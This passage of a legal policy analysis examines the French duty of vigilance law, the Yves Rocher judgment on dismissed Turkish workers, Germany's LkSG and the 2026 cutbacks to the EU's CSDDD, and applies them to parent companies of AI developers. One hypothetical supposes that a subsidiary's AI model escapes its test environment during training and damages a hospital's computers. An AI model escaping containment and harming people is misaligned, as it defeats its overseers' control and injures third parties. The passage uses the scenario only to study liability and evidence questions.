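The Council left the daily penalty in place. A judge can attach it only to an order, so the company already knows what it has to do. The Council also upheld the action for damages, reasoning that Parliament had only applied the ordinary French rules on fault, under which a claimant must show a direct causal link between the company's own breach and the harm. The parent is not automatically liable for what its subsidiary did, but it can be liable for harm suffered abroad.

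### Early cases lost on procedure

Companies first argued that these cases belonged in the commercial courts, whose judges come from business. French courts were divided on this until December 2021, when Parliament gave the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) exclusive jurisdiction. The climate case against TotalEnergies moved from Nanterre to Paris in February 2022, two years after it began.

The next obstacle was the formal notice. Bounfour and Chatelain describe three cases over foreign projects that claimants lost because of it:

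- Indigenous people and their supporters sued the electricity company EDF over a wind farm in Mexico. They had given notice about EDF's 2019 plan, but EDF had since published a new one. In November 2021 the judge held that they should have sent a new notice.
- Claimants sued the utility company Suez over a contaminated water supply in Chile. A judge rejected the case in June 2023 on similar grounds.
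- Several organisations brought summary proceedings against TotalEnergies over oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania. In February 2023 the court held that their demands had changed too much between the notice and the hearing.

In most of the early cases, judges also suspended proceedings and told the parties to meet a mediator. The claimants suing the supermarket group Casino over beef and deforestation in South America refused to negotiate. They argued that the dispute concerned the public and needed a public decision.

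On 18 June 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal, which had created a specialised chamber for vigilance cases, relaxed the rule on notices. It held that a lawsuit must concern the same obligations and categories of risk as the notice, but need not repeat the same demands or cite the same year's plan. It also held that the notice gives the company a chance to comply and does not oblige anyone to negotiate. On this basis, the court revived the EDF case and the climate case against TotalEnergies, but not the Suez case.

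This change would be essential for AI because developers revise their safety documents often. Under the earlier reading, a group could have escaped every lawsuit by publishing a new plan every ten weeks, since each notice would have been out of date before the three months ended.

Three months is still a long time to wait if the subsidiary will finish training a dangerous model in six weeks. An AI law should let a court act without prior notice when the claimant can show that serious harm may occur sooner.

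### The dismissals at Kosan Kozmetik

By early 2026, French courts had decided only two vigilance cases on the merits. According to Linklaters, they ordered La Poste to improve its vigilance plan and dismissed a claim against the state-owned railway operator. The next case concerned a Turkish make-up factory.

Laboratoires de Biologie Végétale Yves Rocher is the parent of the Rocher cosmetics group. In 2012 it bought 51% of two Turkish companies that made and sold the Flormar brand. One of them, Kosan Kozmetik, ran a factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. The founder's two sons kept the other 49% and managed the business from day to day.

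The union Petrol-İş began recruiting at the factory in January 2018, and 157 of the 379 workers had joined by April. Kosan Kozmetik challenged the union's right to represent them and began dismissing union members, starting with twelve on 23 March. By September it had dismissed more than 130. Turkish labour inspectors concluded in June that the workers had suffered "union oppression".

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), quoted several of the workers. One driver said managers accused him of stealing stock he had left in his lorry, although their own records showed nothing was missing. Another said managers encouraged staff to report colleagues through an anonymous hotline and rewarded informers with promotions. If he was right, managers can use a subsidiary's hotline against the workers it should protect.

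The parent commissioned an audit in July 2018 and placed the Turkish companies under the group's direct supervision. In March 2019 Kosan Kozmetik signed a settlement covering 126 of the dismissed workers, but it kept dismissing union members until July 2019.

Petrol-İş and two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, gave the parent formal notice in April 2020. They sued in March 2022 with 34 former workers, and another 47 joined in 2023.

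### Why French law applied in Turkey

The parent argued that Turkish law should decide the case. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a court normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. Turkish law gave the workers two years to sue, so they would have been too late.

But Rome II lets a court apply its own country's rules instead if that country considers them crucial to its public interests. These are called overriding mandatory provisions, and the judges found that the vigilance law qualified. Its sponsors had written in 2015 that it should prevail over foreign law. It was meant to make French companies answer for harm in their operations abroad, which it could not do if it applied only to harm in France. The defendant was also a French company with duties under a French statute, which gave the case a close enough connection to France.

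As a fallback, the parent argued that even if the vigilance duties overrode Turkish law, the ordinary rules on damages and time limits did not. The judges rejected this too and applied France's five-year limit. They counted from June 2020, when the parent first published its vigilance plans, because the workers could not have known before then what the plans left out.

### What the parent did wrong

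The vigilance plans for 2017 and 2018 analysed risks at suppliers but not at the group's own subsidiaries. The parent said that it had started with suppliers because it knew least about them and the risks there were greatest, and that it had planned to include its own activities from 2019.

The judges accepted that a company may deal with the gravest risks first, but held that it must examine its subsidiaries before deciding that they are less risky. The parent's auditor had made a similar point in June 2020, noting that the plan concentrated on the supply chain despite the conflict in Turkey and problems with water use in Morocco. The judges also held that neither a code of conduct for the Turkish staff nor the measures taken after the dismissals could make up for the missing analysis.

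Unlike the villagers in *Vedanta*, the workers did not have to prove that the parent had taken part in managing the site. The parent owed the duty because it controlled the subsidiary, even though the founder's sons ran the factory. Under such a rule, an AI parent would lose much of the benefit of leaving a dangerous training run to local managers.

### How the workers proved causation

The parent pointed out that managers in Turkey had dismissed the workers, and it denied that a better plan in France would have stopped them. It argued that the workers had, at most, lost a chance of keeping their jobs. French courts award damages for a lost chance when they can't be sure that the defendant would have prevented the harm by acting properly. If a proper plan had a 40% chance of saving a worker from a €10,000 loss, the worker would receive €4,000.

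The judges rejected this argument and awarded the workers compensation without any such reduction. They relied on what the parent knew and what it could do:

- Before the purchase in 2012, a consultant had warned the parent that Turkish employers tended to resist unions, and had even named Petrol-İş as the likely union.
- Reports by the International Labour Organization described frequent violations of union rights in Turkey.
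- Emails from April 2018 showed that the parent knew about the recruitment campaign and worried that labour costs might rise by 40%.
- By claiming that it had reacted with an action plan in June 2018, the parent had acknowledged that it had the power to intervene.

The judges concluded that the parent would have prevented the dismissals if it had taken the risk seriously in its plans. In *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen report substantial criticism of this reasoning. The judges came close to presuming causation from a poor plan, and they used measures taken after the harm as evidence of what the parent could have done before it.

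The reasoning is more convincing for five of the six workers who won. They lost their jobs in 2019, when the parent had known about the conflict for months and was already supervising the factory more closely. The sixth was among the twelve dismissed on 23 March 2018. The parent's first plan was attached to a report for a shareholders' meeting that May, so it is less clear that a better plan would have saved his job.

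### The settlement and the sums awarded

Of the 81 workers, 72 had accepted the 2019 settlement, giving up every claim connected with their employment at Kosan Kozmetik in exchange for payment. The parent had not signed the agreement, but under French case law a third party can rely on a waiver in a settlement. The judges also found that the workers had not shown any harm separate from what the subsidiary had already compensated, so they declared the 72 claims inadmissible.

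Nine workers remained, and three of them lost. One had already won compensation in Turkey. The other two had submitted their identity cards but no account of how they lost their jobs. The judges also found too little independent evidence for the claims about sex discrimination and unsafe working conditions.

| Claimant | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Each successful worker | €70,000 for a woman, €45,000 for a man | €8,000 |
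| Petrol-İş | €50,000 | €40,000 |
| Sherpa and ActionAid France | €1 each | €1 each |

The damages totalled €88,002, of which the six workers received €48,000 between them. The invented AI group turns over that total in about 20 minutes. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* notes that the judges explained little about how they arrived at these sums.

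The parent had to pay even if it appealed. On the day of the judgment, the group said it would decide whether to appeal once it had received the text, according to Boursorama's *Devoir de vigilance*. Bright and colleagues mention no appeal in their 1 August 2026 analysis.

### What happened when the parent sold the subsidiary

The claimants originally asked for damages and an order to improve the vigilance plan. The parent bought the rest of Kosan Kozmetik in 2021 and sold the whole company to a Turkish buyer in 2024. The claimants then dropped their request for an order because the group no longer controlled the factory. The sale did not affect the claim for damages, since the breach and the harm had occurred while the group owned the company.

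An AI group could likewise sell its Gulf subsidiary, together with the half-trained model, if a court was about to order better safeguards there. The parent would remain liable for past harm, but the danger would remain under a new owner that might have no due diligence duties. An AI law should therefore let the court or the supervisory authority block such a sale, or make it conditional on the buyer accepting the same safeguards.

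### Breakthrough or near-empty remedy

The judgment was a victory for the unions and associations, and IndustriALL calls it a landmark in *French court holds Yves Rocher accountable for workers’ rights violations in Türkiye* (2026). Bright and colleagues emphasise that this was the first time a court made a French parent pay for harm resulting from a defective vigilance plan. They also think the court's approach to causation greatly reduces one of the biggest obstacles to suing a parent company.

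Valori's *In Francia arriva la prima condanna per violazione della legge* calls the ruling half a victory, because most of the workers got nothing from the lawsuit. They had protested outside the factory for 300 days before the settlement, which one of them said they were forced to accept "because we were hungry."

In *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the lawyer Pınar Kara considers the ruling on the settlement the most dangerous part of the judgment. The subsidiary's duties came from Turkish employment law and the parent's from the French vigilance law, so she doubts that a settlement with one should release the other. She finds such a release especially hard to justify for the violation of workers' union rights, which the judges treated as distinct from the loss of income. She also warns that people in urgent need will take a quick settlement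 over a French lawsuit that may last for years and fail.

The judges reasoned that French law compensates a loss only once. But a court can avoid double payment by deducting what the claimant has already received. A worker who lost €8,000 in total and got €5,000 from the settlement would then receive another €3,000.

Both readings seem right. The judges' rule could lead to large awards where the losses are large, as they would be for a hospital. But a parent can avoid most of those awards if its subsidiary settles early and cheaply with people who don't yet know about the parent's role. An AI law could provide that a settlement releases the parent only if the agreement names it, the claimant had independent legal advice, and the parent had disclosed its part in the events.

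### Liability under the LkSG and the CSDDD

Unlike the French law, Germany's LkSG rules out civil liability for a breach of its duties (section 3). Section 11 lets a German union or non-governmental organisation sue on behalf of a victim whose most important rights, such as life or health, may have been violated. This helps victims who can't afford a lawsuit in Germany, but the claim still needs a basis in ordinary law.

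A court would usually apply the law of the country where the harm occurred to that claim. In 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed a case against the German clothing retailer KiK over a factory fire in Karachi that had killed more than 250 people, because the claim was too late under Pakistani law. The LkSG, which was not yet in force, would not have changed the time limit. The Turkish workers avoided the same problem because of the French vigilance law.

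The original CSDDD was closer to the French law. Article 29(1) required every member state to make a company liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end harm and the failure damaged someone's legally protected interests. A company was not liable if only its business partners had caused the damage. Omnibus I deleted Article 29(1) in 2026 but kept other parts of the article.

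| Rule in Article 29 | 2024 version | Since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for breach of the duties | Compulsory in every member state | Each state decides |
| Full compensation, without punitive damages | Yes | Yes, if national law makes the company liable |
| At least five years to sue | Yes | Yes |
| Court orders to disclose evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Unions and associations suing for victims | States had to allow it on reasonable conditions | No longer required |
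| Priority over foreign law | Yes | No longer required |

The remaining rules, including the right to full compensation, help victims only in countries where national law makes the company liable. France's vigilance law already does this. In *Yves Rocher*, the judges noted that the amendment did not prevent states from creating or keeping their own liability rules.

### The case for national liability rules

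*The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026), by Berlin law professor Giesela Rühl, argues that member states should introduce civil liability even though the directive no longer requires it. Rühl wants them to use the advantages of private enforcement, meaning lawsuits by victims. She adds that states should ensure victims can effectively pursue their claims in European courts.

Events in Germany support her. BAFA opened almost no checks on its own initiative after the economics ministry intervened, and victims had no claim under the LkSG. Fines also go to the state, so even active enforcement does not compensate victims. And victims may know about harm in a distant subsidiary long before an official in Europe does.

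Access to courts matters for AI because most of the largest developers are American. EU rules let a claimant sue a company in the member state where it has its seat, so a Brazilian hospital could sue a French parent in France. They do not guarantee that a European court will hear a claim against a parent in California, even if the CSDDD covers that parent. A national law would have to create that jurisdiction expressly.

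Under the French model, the claimant must prove the parent's own fault, which weakens the opponents' usual argument that a company should pay only for its own wrongs. Opponents also argue that companies will abandon risky countries to avoid lawsuits, leaving workers there without jobs. This is a real danger when a buyer can easily change suppliers, but it is less of a concern in AI, where closing a subsidiary that cannot train models safely may be the right result.

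A better objection is that national rules will differ. Two identical groups could face different claims for the same accident because one has its seat in Paris and the other in a state without civil liability. AI companies can relocate more easily than mining companies, so some groups might move their seat to the most lenient state. This is a reason to prefer a common European rule, but until there is one, a state that waits for the others leaves victims without a claim against the parent.

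### Suing over a model trained abroad

Suppose a law like the French one covers the invented group and the parent has its seat in France. During training, the Gulf subsidiary's model escapes from its test environment and damages a Brazilian hospital's computers. The hospital loses €20m, and several patients are injured.

The hospital and the patients would have standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because each has suffered a loss. Standing is harder to establish if the model escapes but hurts nobody. There is then no harm to compensate, so the only useful claim is for a court order. In France, an association that works on that type of risk may have enough interest to ask for one, but companies are likely to contest this. An AI law should settle the question by giving standing to suitable associations and to the group's own employees.

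Evidence would probably be the greatest obstacle. The Turkish workers could rely on an inspectorate's report and an audit by the parent, and two of them still lost because they hadn't described their dismissals. The hospital may have only the traces an attack left on its servers. The logs that show which model was responsible are in the Gulf, and the subsidiary may have deleted them or overwritten the model with a new version. Rerunning the model may not show whether it was responsible either, because it can behave differently each time.

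The surviving disclosure rule in Article 29 would help the hospital if it could present enough facts to make its claim plausible. But a court can't order a company to produce records that no longer exist. An AI law that makes the parent keep copies of these records for the supervisory authority should also make it keep the model after a serious incident. If the parent doesn't, the court should presume that the missing evidence would have supported the claimant.

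To prove causation, the hospital would have to show that the subsidiary's model carried out the attack, that a fault in its training or containment allowed this, and that proper vigilance by the parent would have prevented it. Suppose experts agree on the first two points. On the third, they estimate that a test by the parent would have had a 60% chance of revealing the fault and that, if it had, there was a 90% chance the parent would have corrected the fault in time. Proper vigilance would then have had a 54% chance of preventing the attack.

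A court that required near-certainty would award nothing. One that compensated the lost chance would award the hospital €10.8m. One that followed *Yves Rocher* might award the full €20m, especially if the parent had ignored earlier warnings. The award should not vary this much depending on which judge hears the case. A statute could presume causation once the claimant has proved a serious breach and harm of the kind the duty is meant to prevent. The parent could then rebut the presumption by proving that the harm would have happened anyway.

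The law should also avoid discouraging parents from fixing problems after an accident. The judges in *Yves Rocher* used the parent's action plan as evidence that it had the power to intervene, so lawyers for an AI parent might advise it to intervene as little as possible. If the statute presumed that a parent can intervene in any subsidiary it controls, claimants would not need to use the parent's fixes as evidence of that power.

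EU law makes proof easier in some other cases. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that a company places on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But only individuals can claim, so the hospital cannot, and the directive does not apply to a model that the group has not yet put on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the output of its AI system, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

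Under the general rule in Rome II, Brazilian law would govern the hospital's claim. If the same model attacked hospitals in 20 countries, a court in Paris might have to apply 20 national laws, each with its own time limit. Under the reasoning in *Yves Rocher*, the court would apply French law instead. Because the amended CSDDD no longer requires this, the drafter of a national AI law should state expressly that its liability rules apply wherever the harm occurs.

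### When the harm exceeds what the parent owns

Even a claimant who overcomes all these obstacles can recover only what the parent can pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent that harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this effect in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose the parent has assets of €3bn, and one of the group's models has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €50bn of damage. The expected harm is €50m a year. But the parent can lose no more than €3bn, so its expected loss is at most €3m a year. A safeguard that costs €10m a year and halves the risk would save the public €25m a year on average. It would save the parent at most €1.5m a year, so the threat of damages doesn't give the parent enough reason to buy it.

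The actual figures may be worse because much of the parent's wealth probably consists of shares in the companies that develop the model, and those shares could be nearly worthless after a disaster. Some victims would also fail to prove their claims. A duty on the parent lets claimants pursue the parent's assets as well as the subsidiary's, but the parent's own shareholders still have limited liability.

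Damages can work well for smaller accidents. The parent can pay a hospital €20m, and the prospect of many such claims should make it more careful. This may also reduce the risk of a larger disaster, if the same safeguards prevent both. But damages can't give the parent enough incentive to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the group anyway.

Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer risks its own money and can charge more for a dangerous training run or refuse to cover it. But few insurers would accept a €50bn risk, so the state would probably bear the rest, as it often does for nuclear accidents. For the largest risks, the law has to rely mainly on orders that a court or authority can give before harm occurs. In the example, an order to install the €10m safeguard would work even though the parent could never pay for the disaster.

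## How the duties were cut back in 2025 and 2026, and whether the reasons hold

In February 2025, the European Commission proposed to cut back the CSDDD, which had been in force for seven months but which no company had yet had to comply with. Germany's governing parties have since agreed to narrow the LkSG to match. A duty for parent companies of AI subsidiaries could meet similar opposition, so anyone drafting one needs to know which arguments against the directive were sound and which of them would apply to AI.

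### One year from proposal to publication

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in November 2024 that she would simplify the directive, along with EU rules on sustainability reporting and green investment. The Commission published two proposals on 26 February 2025, one to postpone the directive and one to change its content. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, passed the postponement within seven weeks, as Fondazione OIC's *Directive (EU) No 2025/794 of 14 April 2025* (2025) records. The postponement gave member states until July 2027, instead of July 2026, to write the directive into national law.

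Changing the directive's content took longer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) got a compromise through Parliament's legal affairs committee on 13 October 2025 by threatening to side with the far right if it was not accepted. Nine days later, the full Parliament refused to open negotiations on that basis. On 13 November, the EPP voted with the far right, and Parliament adopted its position by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions.

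Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. Parliament approved it on 16 December, again with far-right votes, and the Council followed on 24 February 2026. The EU published the amending directive on 26 February, exactly a year after the proposal. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to transpose it, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, five years after the original directive entered into force.

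The amendments raised the size thresholds and limited what a company may ask of its partners. They reduced routine monitoring from every year to every five years and required less consultation of the people affected. They also replaced the duty to end some harmful business relationships with a duty to suspend them. Finally, they removed the requirement for climate transition plans and the EU-wide rule on civil liability, and capped fines at 3% of turnover.

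The largest of these cuts came from Parliament and the Council. Haufe's *Vereinfachung der Anforderungen der CSDDD* points out that they insisted on the higher thresholds, while the Commission's proposal had left the directive's scope unchanged.

### Who wanted the cuts, and why

The European Commission defended the proposal mainly on grounds of competitiveness. It cited intense competition from other countries, a worsening security situation and complaints that large companies were passing the requirements on to small ones that lacked the resources to meet them. It relied heavily on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. According to the report, more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized firms call regulatory obstacles and administrative burden their greatest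 challenge.

The leaders of France and Germany wanted to go further. In May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for the EU to abolish the directive, and President Emmanuel Macron said it should be dropped altogether. German opposition to these laws also extended beyond Merz's party. In late 2024 Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister at the time, told executives that the only thing left to do with the LkSG was to start up the chainsaw, according to taz's *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes*.

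German business associations mostly objected to the national law. In January 2026, after the Bundestag's first reading of the bill to weaken the LkSG, seventeen of them asked for its complete suspension. In a letter summarised in Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, they complained that the bill would abolish the yearly report but keep the due diligence duties and the detailed record-keeping. If the government would not suspend the Act, they wanted it to adopt the EU thresholds at once, because German companies would otherwise have duties that their European competitors did not.

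Oil companies also lobbied the German economics minister, Katherina Reiche. The taz commentary cites research by the newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau and the transparency group FragDenStaat, who found a letter to her from ExxonMobil, Chevron and Koch Industries. The companies wanted her to get rid of the directive or, failing that, to limit it to companies with turnover above €1.5bn. The final text uses the same figure, though this alone doesn't show that the letter caused it. ExxonMobil is too large to fall below that threshold, so it can't have proposed it to exempt itself.

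In the trade deal made at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, the EU promised the United States that it would ensure the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, according to García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*. But US companies with enough sales in the EU are still covered, on terms that the law firm Reed Smith calls stricter than those for EU companies. García Esteban adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need to comply with the directive.

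Some businesses opposed the cuts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists more than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, that urged the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules, and 19 German companies that asked for predictable rules. Companies that have already paid for due diligence have an interest in rules that make their competitors pay for it too.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

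Opponents of the cuts argued that, at the request of large companies, the Commission was dismantling a compromise that Parliament and the member states had only just reached. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, blamed "relentless corporate lobbying". Opponents also objected to how the Commission had prepared its proposal, and in April 2025 eight organisations, led by the environmental law group ClientEarth and including Friends of the Earth Europe, complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions.

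The Commission's internal rules normally require a public consultation and an impact assessment (a study of the likely effects of several policy options) before a proposal of this size, but they allow exceptions for urgent matters. The Commission claimed urgency and instead published a shorter analytical document, based largely on its 2022 impact assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) reports that the complainants found this illogical. They argued that the 2022 assessment had supported a broad law, so if circumstances had changed enough to justify a narrower one, the Commission needed new evidence.

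The Commission answered that its internal rules are not legally binding and that it had consulted widely. Its list of consultations only weakly supports the second claim. The 2023 call for evidence asked which *reporting* requirements were most burdensome, and two public events in 2024 were about reporting standards. Apart from letters and private meetings, its only consultations on due diligence were two meetings on 5 and 6 February 2025, three weeks before it published the proposal. ClientEarth complains that such meetings give big lobbies too much weight.

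The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found in November 2025 that the procedural failings in this proposal and two unrelated ones together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leadership could call almost anything urgent. It had also kept poor records of its decision to skip the usual steps and failed to seek a balanced range of views. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* reports that the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal, though even its fast-track procedure normally allows 48.

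These findings did not change the directive. Parliament had already voted, and negotiators reached their deal two weeks later. Anjinho closed the case in June 2026 after the Commission promised to record and publish its reasons for skipping steps in future. But according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), the Commission now counts a "political context creating a need for urgent action" as a sign of urgency, which leaves it nearly as free to skip steps as before.

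The cuts could still be justified despite the bad procedure, and the Ombudsman did not examine whether they were. The Commission had reason to hurry at first, since member states were due to transpose the original directive by July 2026, but the postponement of April 2025 gave it another year. The Commission replied that postponing the directive without proposing changes would have left companies uncertain for longer. That is probably true, but the negotiations lasted until December anyway, and the Commission could have used those months to study the effects.

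### How many companies are left

The next table compares estimates of how many companies or groups the laws cover. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals, made the EU estimate. The German estimate for the directive comes from Misereor, a Catholic aid organisation. taz's *Reformpaket der Koalition* gives the figure for the LkSG without saying who calculated it.

| Estimate | What it counts | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Reduction |
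|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMO | EU-based groups under the CSDDD | Just under 3,400 | About 965 | About 72% |
| Misereor | Companies in Germany under the CSDDD | 2,700 | 120 | 96% |
| taz | Companies under the LkSG, if Germany adopts the EU scope | About 5,200 | About 150 | 97% |

SOMO counts 1,447 groups, containing 2,907 companies, under the new thresholds. About a third of the groups have their headquarters outside the EU, and the table leaves these out so that both of its figures refer to EU groups. The "before" figure for the LkSG is Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's total for 2024 onwards. taz itself describes 150 as about 10% of the companies once covered, perhaps because it started from an earlier, smaller total.

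Misereor and SOMO cannot have counted the same thing, because Germany would then have had 2,700 of the EU's 3,400 groups. Misereor probably counted individual companies. Both organisations opposed the cuts and had some interest in making them look large, but an official Swiss figure suggests that the German estimates are about right. The Swiss government expects its proposed law, which has practically the same thresholds, to cover between 30 and 60 groups, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat kommt bei Konzernverantwortung der Wirtschaft entgegen*. Germany's economy is roughly five times as large as Switzerland's, which would imply between 150 and 300 groups in Germany.

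### Germany's plan to copy the EU scope

In July 2026 Germany's coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to transpose the directive "one to one", with nothing added. The LkSG would then apply only to companies above the EU's new thresholds. The Social Democrats had wanted to keep more of the Act, but taz reports that they could not prevail. Two years earlier, before the directive was amended, the previous coalition had planned a smaller reduction, which would have kept about a third of the companies in scope, according to Mieszkowska's *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*.

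The directive does not require Germany to make the planned reduction, since member states may apply its duties to smaller companies. It may not even allow the reduction. Article 1(2) states that the directive is no reason to lower the protection of human rights or the environment that national law provided when the EU adopted the directive. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, an alliance of campaign groups, this clause makes the planned reduction unlawful.

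That argument was much stronger before the 2026 amendment. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* added a sentence to Article 1(2) allowing member states to adjust existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the directive. This seems to permit what Germany is planning. Opponents would have to show that the new sentence itself violates higher law, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

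But the exception may be narrower than the German government needs. It covers changes that bring a national law into line with the directive, and recital 35 refers to making them "when implementing that Directive". If Germany copied the EU scope immediately and left the other duties for later, as the associations proposed, a court might not count this as alignment. The same applies to the bill that would stop BAFA fining a company for having no risk analysis. The directive makes risk analysis compulsory and requires effective penalties, so removing the fine would move German law further from it.

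The associations' argument about competition also depends partly on the EU's cuts. The original directive would have given many more companies throughout the EU similar duties, so many German companies would have been at little disadvantage to French or Italian ones under the LkSG. After the EU raised its thresholds, a German company with 2,000 employees had duties that its European competitors would never have. The Swiss government made much the same argument when it copied the EU figures. Blick's *Konzernverantwortung* reports that Swiss business associations had attacked an earlier draft for going further than Omnibus I. A cut in one jurisdiction can therefore become the main argument for cuts in another.

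### What France has to decide

The French government's plans for its law are less definite, though it too has to transpose the directive by July 2028. It could keep the present employee thresholds, adopt the EU thresholds or combine the two. Copying the EU scope would exclude employers with many staff and modest sales. A cleaning group with 8,000 employees in France and €400m in turnover needs a vigilance plan now, but would not need one under the EU test. But France would have to cover large foreign groups that the present law does not cover, including American AI developers for which it is the responsible member state.

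France has less freedom over the contents of a plan. The amended Article 4 forbids national rules that diverge from the directive on how companies identify risks. In the La Poste case, French judges required a risk map that shows precisely what in the business causes each serious risk. Under the directive, a company begins by identifying only "general areas" of risk, so it could argue that the La Poste standard is now too strict. French judges could reply that the later in-depth assessment has to establish the causes and severity of each harm, so their standard would still apply to the areas that matter most. Parliament could avoid years of argument by writing that reading into the transposing law.

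### Whether due diligence costs too much

Nobody had measured the cost of complying with the CSDDD when the EU cut it back, because no company had to comply yet. The debate relied on forecasts and on surveys about regulation in general. The figures from the Draghi report, for example, show that companies dislike regulation, but not how much of the burden comes from due diligence.

The Commission estimated what its proposal would save. It took the costs per company from its 2022 assessment, updated them for inflation and later changes to the law, and used assumptions to estimate each amendment's effect. It expected the largest savings from limiting most due diligence to direct business partners and from monitoring every five years instead of every year. Parliament and the Council rejected the first of these changes, so the published savings are for a version of the law that the EU never passed.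 Parliament and the Council also raised the thresholds, which was the most drastic cut. The Commission had not proposed this, so there was no official estimate of what it would save.

Forecasts suggest that due diligence laws impose a modest cost on large companies. A 2020 study for the Commission by BIICL and its partners, based on a survey of businesses, put the extra cost of mandatory due diligence at less than 0.01% of revenue for large companies and a considerably higher share for small ones. The Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, citing his government's assessment, called the economic effects of the Swiss bill moderate. The German government estimated that the yearly LkSG report would cost about €800 per company. These are forecasts, and companies may not know in advance what a new duty will cost them. Still, they come from bodies without a direct financial stake, and none supports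 the claim that due diligence seriously damages a large company.

These estimates are of little use for AI. For the invented group, 0.01% of turnover is €240,000 a year, which might pay for two or three specialists. Testing a model properly before each large training run would cost far more. An AI duty would probably cost each company more than the CSDDD, and its supporters should admit this from the start. They can argue that a group with a turnover of €2.4bn can afford €10m for safety, about 0.4% of the total, and that a responsible developer would spend much of that anyway.

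### Whether small suppliers end up paying

The complaint about small suppliers has better evidence. Mieszkowska cites a survey of 525 factories in which the typical factory already underwent three to five social audits a year, which are inspections of working conditions on behalf of its customers. Some factories reported more than 16. The factories usually paid for the audits themselves, at a cost of $5,000 to $20,000 a year each.

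The survey comes from WRAP, which certifies factories and so benefits if buyers accept one certificate instead of many separate audits. It also covers the period before the CSDDD applied, so it can't show what the directive would add. But it shows that large buyers pass on the cost of checking when they can, and Mieszkowska reasonably expects a legal duty to give them another reason to do so. The original directive made the company pay for verifying a small partner's compliance, which would have prevented only some of this cost-shifting.

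The Commission also assessed the savings for small firms only "qualitatively", without figures, although protecting those firms was one of its main reasons for acting.

Raising the size threshold is an indirect way to help a small supplier. If a factory sells to ten large companies and the new thresholds exempt seven of them, it may receive three questionnaires instead of ten, but each can be as long as before. Workers elsewhere in those seven companies' supply chains also lose their protection. The new limits on what a company may ask help suppliers directly, and the EU could have adopted them without changing the thresholds.

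### Whether foreign rivals gain an advantage

The directive gives foreign rivals less of an advantage within the EU market than its critics imply, because it also binds foreign companies that sell enough there. About a third of the groups that SOMO counts under the new thresholds are foreign. A European company competing in Africa or South America has a stronger complaint, because its Chinese rival may sell too little in the EU to be bound by the directive.

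The French law has applied since 2017 with a sharp size threshold, so economists could estimate this disadvantage by comparing the exports and investment of companies just above 5,000 employees with those of companies just below it. Neither the Commission's defence of Omnibus I nor the German associations' public case against the LkSG relies on such a comparison. The disadvantage may be real, but neither has shown how large it is.

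### Whether companies leave poor countries

Critics who care about workers in poor countries worry that companies will leave risky places instead of improving conditions there. The Commission itself identified this danger in its 2022 impact assessment. Mieszkowska, a legal adviser at a human rights foundation, predicts that many companies facing fines and lawsuits will look for a "quick fix" and drop individual suppliers or whole countries.

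The best evidence for this concerns an American law. In 2010 the US Congress required listed companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Many buyers responded by avoiding the region. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared villages near the affected mines with other villages, before and after the law. On its most conservative estimate, infant deaths near the mines rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) used a similar method and found 44% more battles and 28% more violence against civilians.

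These were independent academic studies with comparison groups, which makes them much stronger evidence than a survey of managers' intentions. But they don't isolate the effect of the American law very well, because the Congolese government banned mining in the same area for about six months from September 2010. The American law also differed from the European ones. Under it, a company could avoid awkward disclosures by buying elsewhere, whereas the CSDDD requires a company to try to improve conditions first.

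The 2026 amendments reduced the danger further. A company no longer has to end a relationship when its other measures fail. Instead, it must suspend the relationship as a last resort, unless doing so would foreseeably cause manifestly more harm than the problem itself. This seems to be one of the few real improvements in Omnibus I.

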